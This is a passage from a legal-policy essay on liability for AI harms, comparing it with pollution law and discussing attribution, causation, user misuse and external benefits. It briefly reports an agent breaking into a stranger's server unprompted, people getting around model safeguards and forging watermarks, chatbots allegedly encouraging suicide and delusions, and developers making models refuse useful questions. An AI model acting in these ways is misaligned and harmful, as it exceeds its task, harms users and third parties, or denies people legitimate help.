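Liability may lead companies to keep worse records. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from producing evidence that their products cause harm, and that strict liability discourages them even more. Under negligence, a company can at least cite its testing to show that it took care. Companies probably have the same reason to avoid keeping logs, unless a missing log counts against them.

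### Watermarks and style

Without a provider's log, the only evidence may be in the output. A developer can build a watermark into a model's text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described one such scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green one. Readers notice little, but anyone who knows the rule for dividing the words can count the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

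Accidental false matches can therefore be very rare, but an attacker can create them deliberately. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), showed that an attacker could spend under $50 to learn a watermark's pattern, then forge or remove it with an average success rate above 80 percent. A forged watermark could make an innocent developer look responsible. Malware is also hard to watermark, because code often leaves little choice about what comes next. People who run an open-weight model themselves can usually leave the watermark out.

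Models also have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues did the same for computer programs and reached 95.4 percent accuracy with five models.

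A different test checks whether one model was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes giving two models the same prompts and checking whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. Between 90 and 95 percent of the models the test flagged as derived from another were, and it caught 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The test could help trace an open-weight model that someone has modified and renamed. But the largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters (the weights), far fewer than the leading models have.

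A civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not, so a 5 percent error rate would be acceptable. The bigger weakness is that each classifier chose from a short list certain to include the right answer. If the malware came from a sixth model, a five-way classifier would still pick one of the five. An attacker can also disguise the source by editing the code or asking one model to rewrite what another produced, whereas nobody was trying to disguise the oil from Macondo.

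### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Knowing whose model was involved does not establish whether the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives two examples. In one, a model may have enabled a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the attacker could not otherwise have carried out. In the other, a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after using a chatbot. A log would record what the chatbot wrote, but it would not establish what the child would have done without it. Courts face the same problem when a disease has many possible causes.

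Under the Superfund law, sending waste to a site is enough to make a company liable, without proof that its waste caused the harm. That proof is harder to drop from a law that compensates injured people, because a chatbot company might then have to pay for every suicide among its users, including those it had tried to prevent.

Under negligence, the victim must also show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If a developer skips a safety test and its model then gives someone dangerous advice, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the harm, perhaps by delaying the model's release. Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be very hard because the models are so opaque. He considers this a reason for strict liability, under which the missing test is irrelevant.

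Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, a court may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a sailor fell overboard, and the crew didn't notice he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain chose not to attempt a rescue. The defendant had to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that an attempt would have saved the sailor.

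That is a good answer where the developer was plainly careless. It helps less where the developer was careful, or where the victim has little evidence either way, because judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the proof of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan expects judges to keep covertly weighing carelessness under strict liability, and suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that they might become stricter about causation if they stopped. Even so, Weil is right that strict liability spares the victim from proving carelessness, though the victim must still prove what the model did.

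### Three models and a $100 million loss

Suppose malware causes a loss of $100 million. Investigators are certain that one of three models wrote it, but they don't know which one. The models belong to developers A, B and C, and account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of all use, respectively. Suppose also that a developer would be liable if the victim could prove that its model wrote the malware. The table gives the outcome under four rules if nobody finds more evidence.

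| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 | $0 | One model with a probability above 50 percent |
| Alternative liability | Up to $100m | Up to $100m | Up to $100m | Every possible culprit in court, each having wrongfully put the victim at risk |
| Market-share liability | $50m | $30m | $20m | Interchangeable products and reliable shares |
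| Joint and several liability | $0, or up to $100m if all three contributed | Same | Same | Several parties already liable for one indivisible loss |

The victim never collects more than $100 million. Under the usual rule the victim gets nothing, because the probability that A's model wrote the program is exactly 50 percent. If it were 51 percent, A could owe the full amount, though courts are wary of deciding a case on statistics alone. Across 100 such attacks, A's model would have written about 50 of the programs, yet A would pay nothing. A one-point increase in the probability could make A pay for all 100 attacks.

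Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell who had fired it. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. The rule works less well if a fourth model might have written the malware and its developer isn't in court. It also requires each defendant to have done something wrong. Both hunters had been careless, but two of the three AI developers may have done nothing except offer a useful product. A legislature could make releasing the model enough for the rule to apply, and C could then be liable for all the harm on a 20 percent chance that its model wrote the malware.

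Under this rule, a developer with a closed model might also be able to clear itself by searching its logs, while a developer whose model runs on other people's computers could not. Ramakrishnan observes that the ordinary rules on causation reward the riskier choice of open release, because a victim will find it harder to show that an open-weight model was the one used. Shifting the burden of proof would reverse that incentive, but it might go too far, since developers of open-weight models would then pay for some attacks that didn't involve their models.

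Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff developed cancer years after her mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The same California court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each pay in proportion to its own share unless it could show it had not made the pills. California later confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so if C were bankrupt, the victim in the malware example would generally be $20 million short. According to Ramakrishnan, asbestos has been by far the more important example in practice, because courts radically changed the ordinary proof requirements, which would have left many cancer patients unable to recover from any manufacturer.

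The DES rule suits AI less well because models differ in ways that the pills did not. Suppose C's safeguards are weak, so its model produces malware four times as often per unit of use as the others. Weighting each developer's share of use by this difference puts C's share of the risk at 50 percent, A's at about 31 and B's at about 19. Dividing the loss by general use would charge A $50 million instead of about $31 million, and C $20 million instead of $50 million, so C would benefit from its weak safeguards. A fair division needs figures on misuse, which the developers are best placed to collect but have little reason to publish.

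Joint and several liability would matter if the attacker had used all three models, say one to find the flaw and two to write the code, but it does not help to identify a source. Under a rule modelled on the Superfund law, the victim would have to show that the attacker had used each model for this kind of work, but not whose code did the damage. The attacker's accounts with the three developers would take the place of the shipping records. A developer's share of general AI use would not be enough, just as Monsanto's share of national chemical production would not have made it liable at Bluff Road.

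Better identification could make these special rules unnecessary. Suppose a classifier identifies C as the source, is right 95 percent of the time, and divides its errors evenly between the other two. The probability that C is the source rises from 20 percent, based on use shares, to about 90 percent, and C owes the full $100 million under the ordinary rule. If the attacker's editing has cut the classifier's accuracy to 60 percent, the probability is only about 43 percent, and the victim again collects nothing.

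### Europe's presumptions

The European Union has dealt with the problem by letting courts presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants need not prove fault, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

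A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect when the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or when it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect, the court presumes causation. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

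The directive would help a person whose AI product has obviously malfunctioned, and the disclosure rule gives companies a reason to keep their logs. The directive would do little for Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes damage to property used solely for business. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have created a presumption of causation in claims based on the fault of AI providers or users, but abandoned it in 2025.

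None of the presumptions establishes which model was involved. In the malware example, a claimant could not ask a court to presume that the product was A's rather than B's, and the disclosure rule applies only once the claimant has someone to sue.

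## Does a user's choice relieve the developer?

Even if a victim can identify the model and prove what it did, the developer may reply that somebody else decided to use it that way. A defendant whose waste has leaked can rarely say this. Once a drum rusts through, the solvent reaches the groundwater without anyone's decision, and the people who drink it don't know it is there. Much of the harm from AI depends on a person who asks a model for something, believes what it writes or acts on it. Chail, for example, had to carry the crossbow to the royal residence himself.

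Pollution can also involve a bad choice, as when somebody stacked those drums on damp ground at Bluff Road, and pollution law has had to decide when one person's bad choice excuses someone else. Some AI harm happens without a user, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

### Other people's acts in pollution law

The Superfund law's third-party defence is its closest equivalent to a developer's claim that the user caused the harm. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 9607*, a defendant must show that the release and the damage resulted solely from someone else's act. That person can't be the defendant's employee or agent, and the act can't have occurred in connection with a direct or indirect contract between them, except one for ordinary carriage by rail. The defendant must also have taken due care with the substance and precautions against what the third party could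 foreseeably do.

Many defendants fail the contract condition. In the California case *Cal. DTSC v. Westside Delivery*, a company had bought polluted land at a tax sale, where the government sells property to recover unpaid taxes. The company had never dealt with the previous owner, who caused the contamination, but the Ninth Circuit held that the two had a contractual relationship, so the company lost the defence (Graber, 2018).

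If AI law copied this condition directly, most developers could not blame their customers, because anyone who opens an account enters a contract by accepting the company's terms. Some courts ask whether the contract related to the hazardous substance, so a developer might argue that a customer's crime falls outside the contract because the terms forbid crime. A developer could more easily blame a thief who stole the weights, but it would still have to prove that it had guarded them with due care and prepared for foreseeable theft. That is close to a negligence test with the burden of proof on the defendant, so even the Superfund law considers care once a defendant blames an outsider.

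A developer might never need the defence, because only responsible parties do. A company that sells a useful product is usually not a responsible party, even if the buyer later spills it. In *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court held that Shell was not liable as an arranger because an arranger must intend to dispose of the substance, and Shell had encouraged its distributor to be more careful with the pesticide. But a company can't escape liability by calling a disposal a sale, because courts look at what the transaction was for.

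Courts also look at who kept control. In *United States v. Aceto Agricultural Chemicals Corp.* (1989), the Eighth Circuit let a claim proceed against pesticide makers that had sent their chemicals to another firm for mixing. The makers owned the chemicals throughout, and the mixing inevitably produced waste.

A developer that posts its weights online may resemble Shell, while one that keeps its model closed looks somewhat more like the pesticide makers in *Aceto*, because it never hands the model over. Neither developer is trying to get rid of anything, so the words "arranged for disposal" don't fit AI. A more useful question to borrow is whether the defendant kept control.

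### Dangerous things and dangerous activities

The common law also distinguishes people who supply dangerous things from people who use them, which may limit strict liability for suppliers even though the common law has no list of responsible parties.

In January 1979 a railroad tank car began leaking acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, at a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Sykes (2007) recounts in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* that American Cyanamid had made the chemical in Louisiana, leased and filled the car, and handed it to a railroad. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons escaped, according to trial judge Moran's *Memorandum and Order*, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. Illinois ordered the company that ran the yard to decontaminate it, and that company sued Cyanamid.

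In 1987, the trial court held Cyanamid, which had shipped the acrylonitrile, strictly liable. ELR's summary of that ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co*, mentions the number of homes near the yard and how severe the harm from a spill could be, even if a spill was unlikely. The Seventh Circuit reversed in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). It reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars, so somebody had probably been careless in maintaining or handling the one that leaked, and ordinary negligence law could deal with that. The court added that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances" but of activities. Cyanamid's activity was shipping, and careful people can ship acrylonitrile fairly safely.

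A federal court in Nebraska followed this reasoning in 2005. According to *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016), it declined to impose strict liability solely on the ground that federal laws classed hydrogen sulfide as hazardous. The Superfund law's list of substances therefore carries little weight in a common-law court, which considers what someone was doing with the substance.

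This is a problem for anyone who calls advanced AI itself ultrahazardous. Critics of the *Indiana Harbor* ruling think it leads courts to reject strict liability whenever they can imagine a careless employee. If they are right, the ruling would also make strict liability for AI very rare, because investigators can nearly always find a safeguard that someone failed to use.

### Sellers, users and thieves

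In July 1982 an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 handgun small enough to hide on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the manufacturers. After a federal court dismissed the claims for negligence and strict product liability, the Burketts argued that designing and marketing such a gun was abnormally dangerous. Their complaint followed the six Restatement factors almost word for word.

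Writing for the Oregon Supreme Court in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc*, Jones (1985) rejected the argument that making and selling guns should carry strict liability. The court had imposed strict liability for burning fields, spraying herbicide from the air, storing natural gas and blasting with dynamite. In all of those cases the defendant's own activity was dangerous, whereas making and selling a gun that works properly is dangerous only because of what somebody does with it later. The court left open whether *using* such a gun might qualify. It also cited cases from other states and federal courts, and found none still standing that supported the Burketts.

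The federal court had also asked whether the inmate's crime would in any case have been a superseding cause, which is a later act, usually by someone else, that a court treats as ending the earlier person's responsibility. The Oregon judges didn't have to answer. In negligence cases, a foreseeable crime often doesn't end the earlier person's responsibility. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may have to compensate a tenant whom a burglar attacks, because the lock is there to keep burglars out.

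Strict liability can be at least as severe once a court finds the defendant's own activity abnormally dangerous. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide an earlier theft. Alaska's supreme court held those responsible for storing the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby property, even though the explosion was a deliberate crime. A developer whose model weights were stolen would be in a similar position if courts treated holding such weights as abnormally dangerous. A developer that had instead sold the wrongdoers access to its model would argue that it was more like the gun makers.

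That argument works better for open-weight developers than for closed ones. A gun maker no longer has the gun when someone fires it, but a company with a closed model runs the model for every request, including a criminal's. The company is both the seller and, in a sense, one of the users. Porcaro would make whoever hosts the model and whoever directs it jointly and severally liable, which at least spares a developer that only made the model. But a developer could then reduce its exposure by publishing the weights and letting others host the model.

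### Training, releasing and running a model

Under the two conditions in the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity must pose a serious physical risk even when everyone takes care, and it must not be in common usage. Whether AI could meet them depends on which activity a court examines.

| Activity | Is there a serious physical risk even if everyone is careful? | Is it uncommon? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing the most advanced models | Possibly, if an agent can escape despite good precautions | Yes, for now |
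| Publishing weights or selling access | Often not, because much of the danger comes from misuse | Yes for the largest models, less so for small ones |
| Running a model for the public | It depends on the task, and controlling machinery is riskier than drafting letters | Probably not |

The first condition assumes that "everyone" takes reasonable care, which makes it hard to count misuse. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital is not taking reasonable care, so the risk of such attacks doesn't show that the activity is dangerous when everyone is careful. An agent that attacks a hospital while everyone around it is taking reasonable care would be much better evidence. Weil argues that reasonable care may not reduce the danger of catastrophic misalignment or misuse far enough, but the wording of the test supports this argument better for misalignment than for misuse.

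Weil thinks frontier training is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power that few organisations can do it. Ramakrishnan replies that more developers, including foreign ones, will soon be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities. That weakens Weil's point only a little, since many firms use dynamite and blasting still isn't something most people do.

The common-usage bar is a bigger obstacle for running models. A comment in the *Restatement (Third)* treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where one company operates them all, because they reach nearly every home. A chatbot that a few companies run for a large part of the public is rather similar. The developer's lawyer would therefore describe the activity as providing a widely used service, the victim's lawyer would describe it as building one of the most powerful models in the world,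 and both could be right.

Some scholars would drop the common-usage requirement. Shavell (2024) calls the requirement a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity, however many accidents it causes. Henson argues instead that courts tolerate common risks because the public has accepted them, whereas people often don't know they are dealing with AI. In a survey Henson cites, only 30 percent of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. This is a good argument about software hidden inside a hospital or an insurance company, but a weaker one about chatbots, which people open on purpose.

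Henson's main example is software of the hidden kind, a tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It passed over many sick Black patients because it predicted future medical costs instead of illness. Choosing patients by how ill they were would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The patients had no part in the decision, though hospital staff did. Henson finds that three of the six older factors favour strict liability, including that reasonable care cannot remove the risk. But changing what the tool predicted cut the measured bias by 84 percent, and a fix that effective makes the case look suitable for negligence.

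Porcaro concedes that the law has traditionally focused on injury and property damage. This is a further limit on liability, and Henson would keep it by excluding purely economic loss. That limit would exclude most of the harm from the Hugging Face break-in, but not an attack that shut down a hospital's equipment and killed a patient. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could extend the law themselves instead of waiting for the courts.

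Weil thinks classifying AI development as abnormally dangerous would fit the category's purpose of covering dangers that care can't remove. He accepts that this would be a substantial innovation for any software project, and he doesn't claim that a court would get there by applying existing rules mechanically. *Burkett* doesn't rule out that classification for a developer's own training and testing, but it is a much more serious obstacle to holding a developer strictly liable for a customer's crime.

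### How much did the user contribute?

The user's part ranges from nothing to nearly everything.

**An agent acting unprompted.** OpenAI had no customer to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face. If a customer gives an agent a lawful task and the agent breaks into a stranger's server while doing it, the customer has contributed more than in the OpenAI case, but has not chosen the crime. The developer might still say that the agent acted on its own.

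The law firm Baker Botts reports that California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The AI is treated like rust in a pollution case, which does not count as a third party. The bill does not create strict liability, however. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* lets defendants present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault. A developer in California can therefore still argue that the user was at fault, and the user can argue that the developer was.

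In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle in January 2026 covering this and several similar cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

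*Raine v. OpenAI* has not settled. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Their lawyers' statement, the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions in his last hours. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

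On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with about a dozen other suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen suits by late July. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and a judge was only beginning to plan how to handle them.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, except where the defendant brought on the person's mental state or had a special duty to protect them, as a psychiatric hospital does. A chatbot that spends months talking with a distressed teenager could plausibly fit the first exception. The second is harder to extend to an app with very many users, although a company that detects a crisis and does nothing is in a weaker position than one that could not have known. The families don't need the pollution comparison here,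 because product liability already gives them a strict liability claim if the courts accept that a chatbot is a product and that this one was defective.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. General strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, which Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept. Courts have been reluctant to impose even negligence liability on ordinary sellers. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers don't have to check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence.

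Weil replies in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful requests. In Weil's example, a company runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, but someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. The company would probably not be negligent, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. But strict liability would give it a reason to delay the release or invent better safeguards.

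This is persuasive when a model carries out most of the crime, for instance by running the scam itself. It doesn't help with the programming tutor, because an honest student and a future thief may ask for the same lessons, and the only reliable safeguard would be to stop teaching. Many real cases will fall between the two. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she also alleges the chatbot encouraged his delusions, which, if true, means it did more than write what he requested.

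In Ramakrishnan's other main example, a university obtains a copy of a developer's model weights and carelessly trains the model further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well have to pay, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Courts already tend to protect the maker of a sound component when another company builds it into a defective product, partly because the maker can't insure against everything its customers might do. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a component such as a valve.

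Under the Superfund law, the developer's contract with the university would probably rule out the third-party defence, but the developer probably wouldn't be a responsible party in the first place, because it sold a useful product. Exempting the developer seems right when the buyer is a competent institution that took over the model and changed it, but less so when the defect was in the original model and the university only failed to notice it. Weil thinks the original developer could plausibly be liable for harm from a somewhat modified open-weight model, although the case for liability weakens as strangers copy and alter the model.

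### What the objection defeats

Ramakrishnan's examples suggest that a user's involvement matters less when the model has plainly malfunctioned. He finds it plausible that a user's family should recover without proving fault if a chatbot started urging the user to commit suicide, or confirmed a delusion that only the user's death could defeat a global conspiracy. But he would not hold the developer strictly liable if the user truthfully said he was a lawyer researching AI liability, discussed hypothetical cases, and later used the information to end his life. Ramakrishnan draws a similar line between a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information and one that suggests a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

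The four examples differ in whether the model did something that no sensible developer would have wanted. The user's choice doesn't distinguish them, because in all four a person reads the output and acts on it. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence for the malfunctions, because a court can infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. That argument concerns whether strict liability is necessary, and it depends little on what the user did.

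The objection therefore rules out making developers pay for everything people do with their models. Strict liability could still apply when an agent enters a stranger's systems unprompted, and perhaps when a chatbot plainly malfunctions. Nor does the objection justify the immunity for misuse that some in the industry want. Ramakrishnan calls such immunity indefensible and would keep negligence claims available against, for example, a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring for signs of distress.

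Another option, used in pollution law, is to hold both parties liable and let them divide the damages later. This works fairly well when both can pay. Monsanto could sue other companies for their shares, but a developer would usually get nothing from a thief or a stalker. Joint and several liability for misuse would in practice make the developer pay for its customers' crimes, leading to the loss of useful services that Ramakrishnan fears.

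The hardest cases combine a malfunction with a user who hurts someone else. After long use of ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Separate suits over the two deaths both include claims for strict liability and negligence. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while the state case continued. If the evidence shows that ChatGPT fed the delusions he acted on, his decision to kill was partly a result of the malfunction and would be a poor reason to excuse the developer. Adams's family would have the stronger claim, since her death did not depend on any choice she made.

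## Do the benefits of AI weaken the case for strict liability?

A developer with no user to blame can still object that strict liability would deprive the public of useful services. For example, the developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 probably earned nothing when Hugging Face used the model to investigate the July 2026 break-in. Economists call this an external benefit, a gain to people who don't pay the party that produces it. If AI produces many such gains, a rule that charges developers for harm but gives them no credit for the gains could leave the public worse off.

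### Who pays and who gains

The argument has four steps:

1. Strict liability makes a firm bear all the harm it causes.
2. Some activities produce large benefits that nobody pays the firm for.
3. A firm that bears all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will cut such an activity back too far.
4. AI is an activity of this kind, and leaking waste is not.

In the model in Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how far an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders. It also depends on whether the people involved expose one another to similar risks, as drivers do. Ramakrishnan applies the point about benefits to foundation models, the models behind today's chatbots and agents. He considers them as general-purpose as computers or the internet, and therefore especially likely to benefit people who never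 pay the developer.

Suppose an AI feature that answers questions about medicines earns its developer $10 million a year. It is worth another $40 million to outsiders, perhaps because patients who use it for free stay out of hospital. Its mistakes cause expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) of $30 million, even though the developer takes reasonable care. Suppose also that an industrial process earns the same amount and causes the same expected harm, but has no benefits for outsiders. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

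| | Firm earns | Outsiders gain | Expected harm | Net gain to society | Firm's result under strict liability | Careful firm's result under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature | 10 | 40 | 30 | +20 | −20, so it withholds the feature | +10, so it offers the feature |
| Polluting process | 10 | 0 | 30 | −20 | −20, so it stops | +10, so it carries on |

Strict liability stops both the pollution and the AI feature, and negligence allows both, though only the pollution should be stopped. More generally, suppose the firm earns *b*, outsiders gain *e* and the expected harm is *h*. Society gains whenever *b* + *e* > *h*, but a strictly liable firm goes ahead only if *b* > *h*, so it wrongly holds back whenever *h* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*. A careful firm under negligence goes ahead whenever *b* > 0, even if *h* is far greater than *b* + *e*.

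Ramakrishnan answers this argument with *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam traction engine. The court reasoned that if the owner's reward from a dangerous machine would not cover the damage, the public was better off without it. But that holds only if the owner's reward is the whole benefit, and in the AI example the owner's reward is $10 million of a $50 million benefit.

Weil makes a similar assumption. If faster AI development is worth the risk, he argues, developers and their customers should be willing to accept higher prices and continue at about the same pace. But customers will pay more only for benefits they receive themselves. If the feature's $40 million went to paying subscribers, the developer could raise its price to cover the harm, and the objection would fail. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of AI's value goes to people who don't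 pay for it. Ramakrishnan infers from the range of uses that this share is large, which is plausible but isn't a measurement.

### Could a subsidy solve the problem?

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that external benefits exist but would keep strict liability and pay a subsidy for them. In his example, each job by a blasting firm causes $5,000 of harm and $1,000 of external benefit, perhaps because the firm hires people who would otherwise be out of work. Ideally the firm would pay $4,000 per job. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, while under negligence it pays nothing as long as it is careful. Adding a $1,000 subsidy to strict liability brings the firm's net payment to $4,000.

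Shavell concedes that neither rule is ideal without the subsidy, and that larger external benefits favour negligence. In the blasting example, the charge is $1,000 too high under strict liability and $4,000 too low under negligence. If the external benefit were $4,000, the charge would be $4,000 too high under strict liability and $1,000 too low under negligence. Judged only by the size of the error in price, the two rules are equally good when the external benefit is half the harm. In the medicines example, the benefit exceeds the harm, so negligence does much better unless somebody pays the subsidy.

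Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also recommends subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to them. He thinks developers should be excused from paying for harm only if there is no more precise way to reward the benefits, and if making them pay would reduce the benefits to outsiders by more than it reduced the risk. He suggests that developers could often make their systems much safer without making them much less useful.

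Suppose the medicines developer could spend $3 million on better checks that cut the expected harm from $30 million to $5 million. Under strict liability, it would pay for them and make a $2 million profit, and society's gain would rise from $20 million to $42 million. Under negligence, liability would give it a reason to pay for them only if a court was likely to decide that reasonable care required them.

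Ramakrishnan replies that a developer can also reduce harm by making its model less helpful. A developer that must pay for every overdose might train its model to refuse most questions about doses. Suppose this also costs $3 million and cuts the harm to $5 million, but reduces the outsiders' gain from $40 million to $5 million. If no paying customers leave, the developer still makes $2 million, but society's gain falls from $20 million to $7 million.

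A general subsidy would not prevent this. If the developer received $40 million whatever its model did, it would make $20 million by answering freely and $42 million by refusing, so it would refuse. The subsidy would have to shrink as the model became less useful, so somebody would have to put a value on particular answers to particular people. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could run such a scheme even for cars, let alone for something with as many uses as AI. He also considers having the government reimburse developers for the damages they pay, but that would amount to a public compensation scheme that injured people could use only by first suing an AI company.

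Strict liability might also lead developers to prefer equally profitable work for businesses over consumer chatbots, because some chatbot users have mental-health problems. Ramakrishnan also cites vaccines. Lawsuits have probably driven some vaccines off the market, and research and supply recovered after Congress shielded the manufacturers. This example shows that liability can suppress a useful product, but it doesn't show that a negligence rule would have kept those vaccines on the market, because the manufacturers had faced more than strict liability.

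The rejoinder is persuasive for a chatbot's answers, because the developer loses little when the chatbot refuses. However, excessive refusals already happen under negligence, which was the main rule in July when commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own investigators. Ramakrishnan admits that legal costs and mistaken verdicts make developers too cautious under negligence as well. But judges in negligence cases can reduce this caution by dismissing weak claims early, and he thinks strict liability would make early dismissal harder.

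### Polluting industries have external benefits too

The table exaggerates the contrast with pollution because it compares a useful AI service with a process that helps only its owner. Neither kind of harm benefits outsiders, since a leaking drum helps nobody and a stolen password helps only the thief. But the industries that produce hazardous waste often do benefit outsiders. Shavell gives the example of a railroad that extends its line to a town. The railroad can't charge each resident what the service is worth to them, so the town may gain more than the railroad earns. Railroads also carry hazardous cargo such as chlorine and crude oil. Similarly, firefighting foam containing PFAS can pollute groundwater, but it also protects people who never bought any.

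Pollution law makes some allowance for useful activities. For example, CERCLA, the Superfund law, excludes federally permitted releases and the normal use of fertiliser. Neither exclusion requires measuring the benefit to outsiders, but both exempt some of the routine pollution that comes from producing food and goods.

Governments also tax some pollution instead of leaving it to lawsuits. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* notes that such taxes are largely confined to pollution, while liability is much more important for other harms. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that everyone harmed by exhaust fumes can't practically sue every driver, so a tax may work better. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be more concentrated, and because nobody knows enough about the risk of each decision to set a tax rate.

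An official who sets a tax or a permit limit can consider how useful an industry is. A court that still uses the older six-factor test can also consider usefulness when deciding whether strict liability applies, but it has less freedom to do so afterward. The difference between AI and polluting industries is one of degree. Chemical makers sell most of what they produce, whereas AI companies give a good deal away through free services and open weights.

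### How carefully, and how often

Negligence mainly affects how carefully people do something (the level of care) and has much less effect on how much of it they do (the level of activity). Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* compares the two rules economically. Weil illustrates the limits of negligence with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

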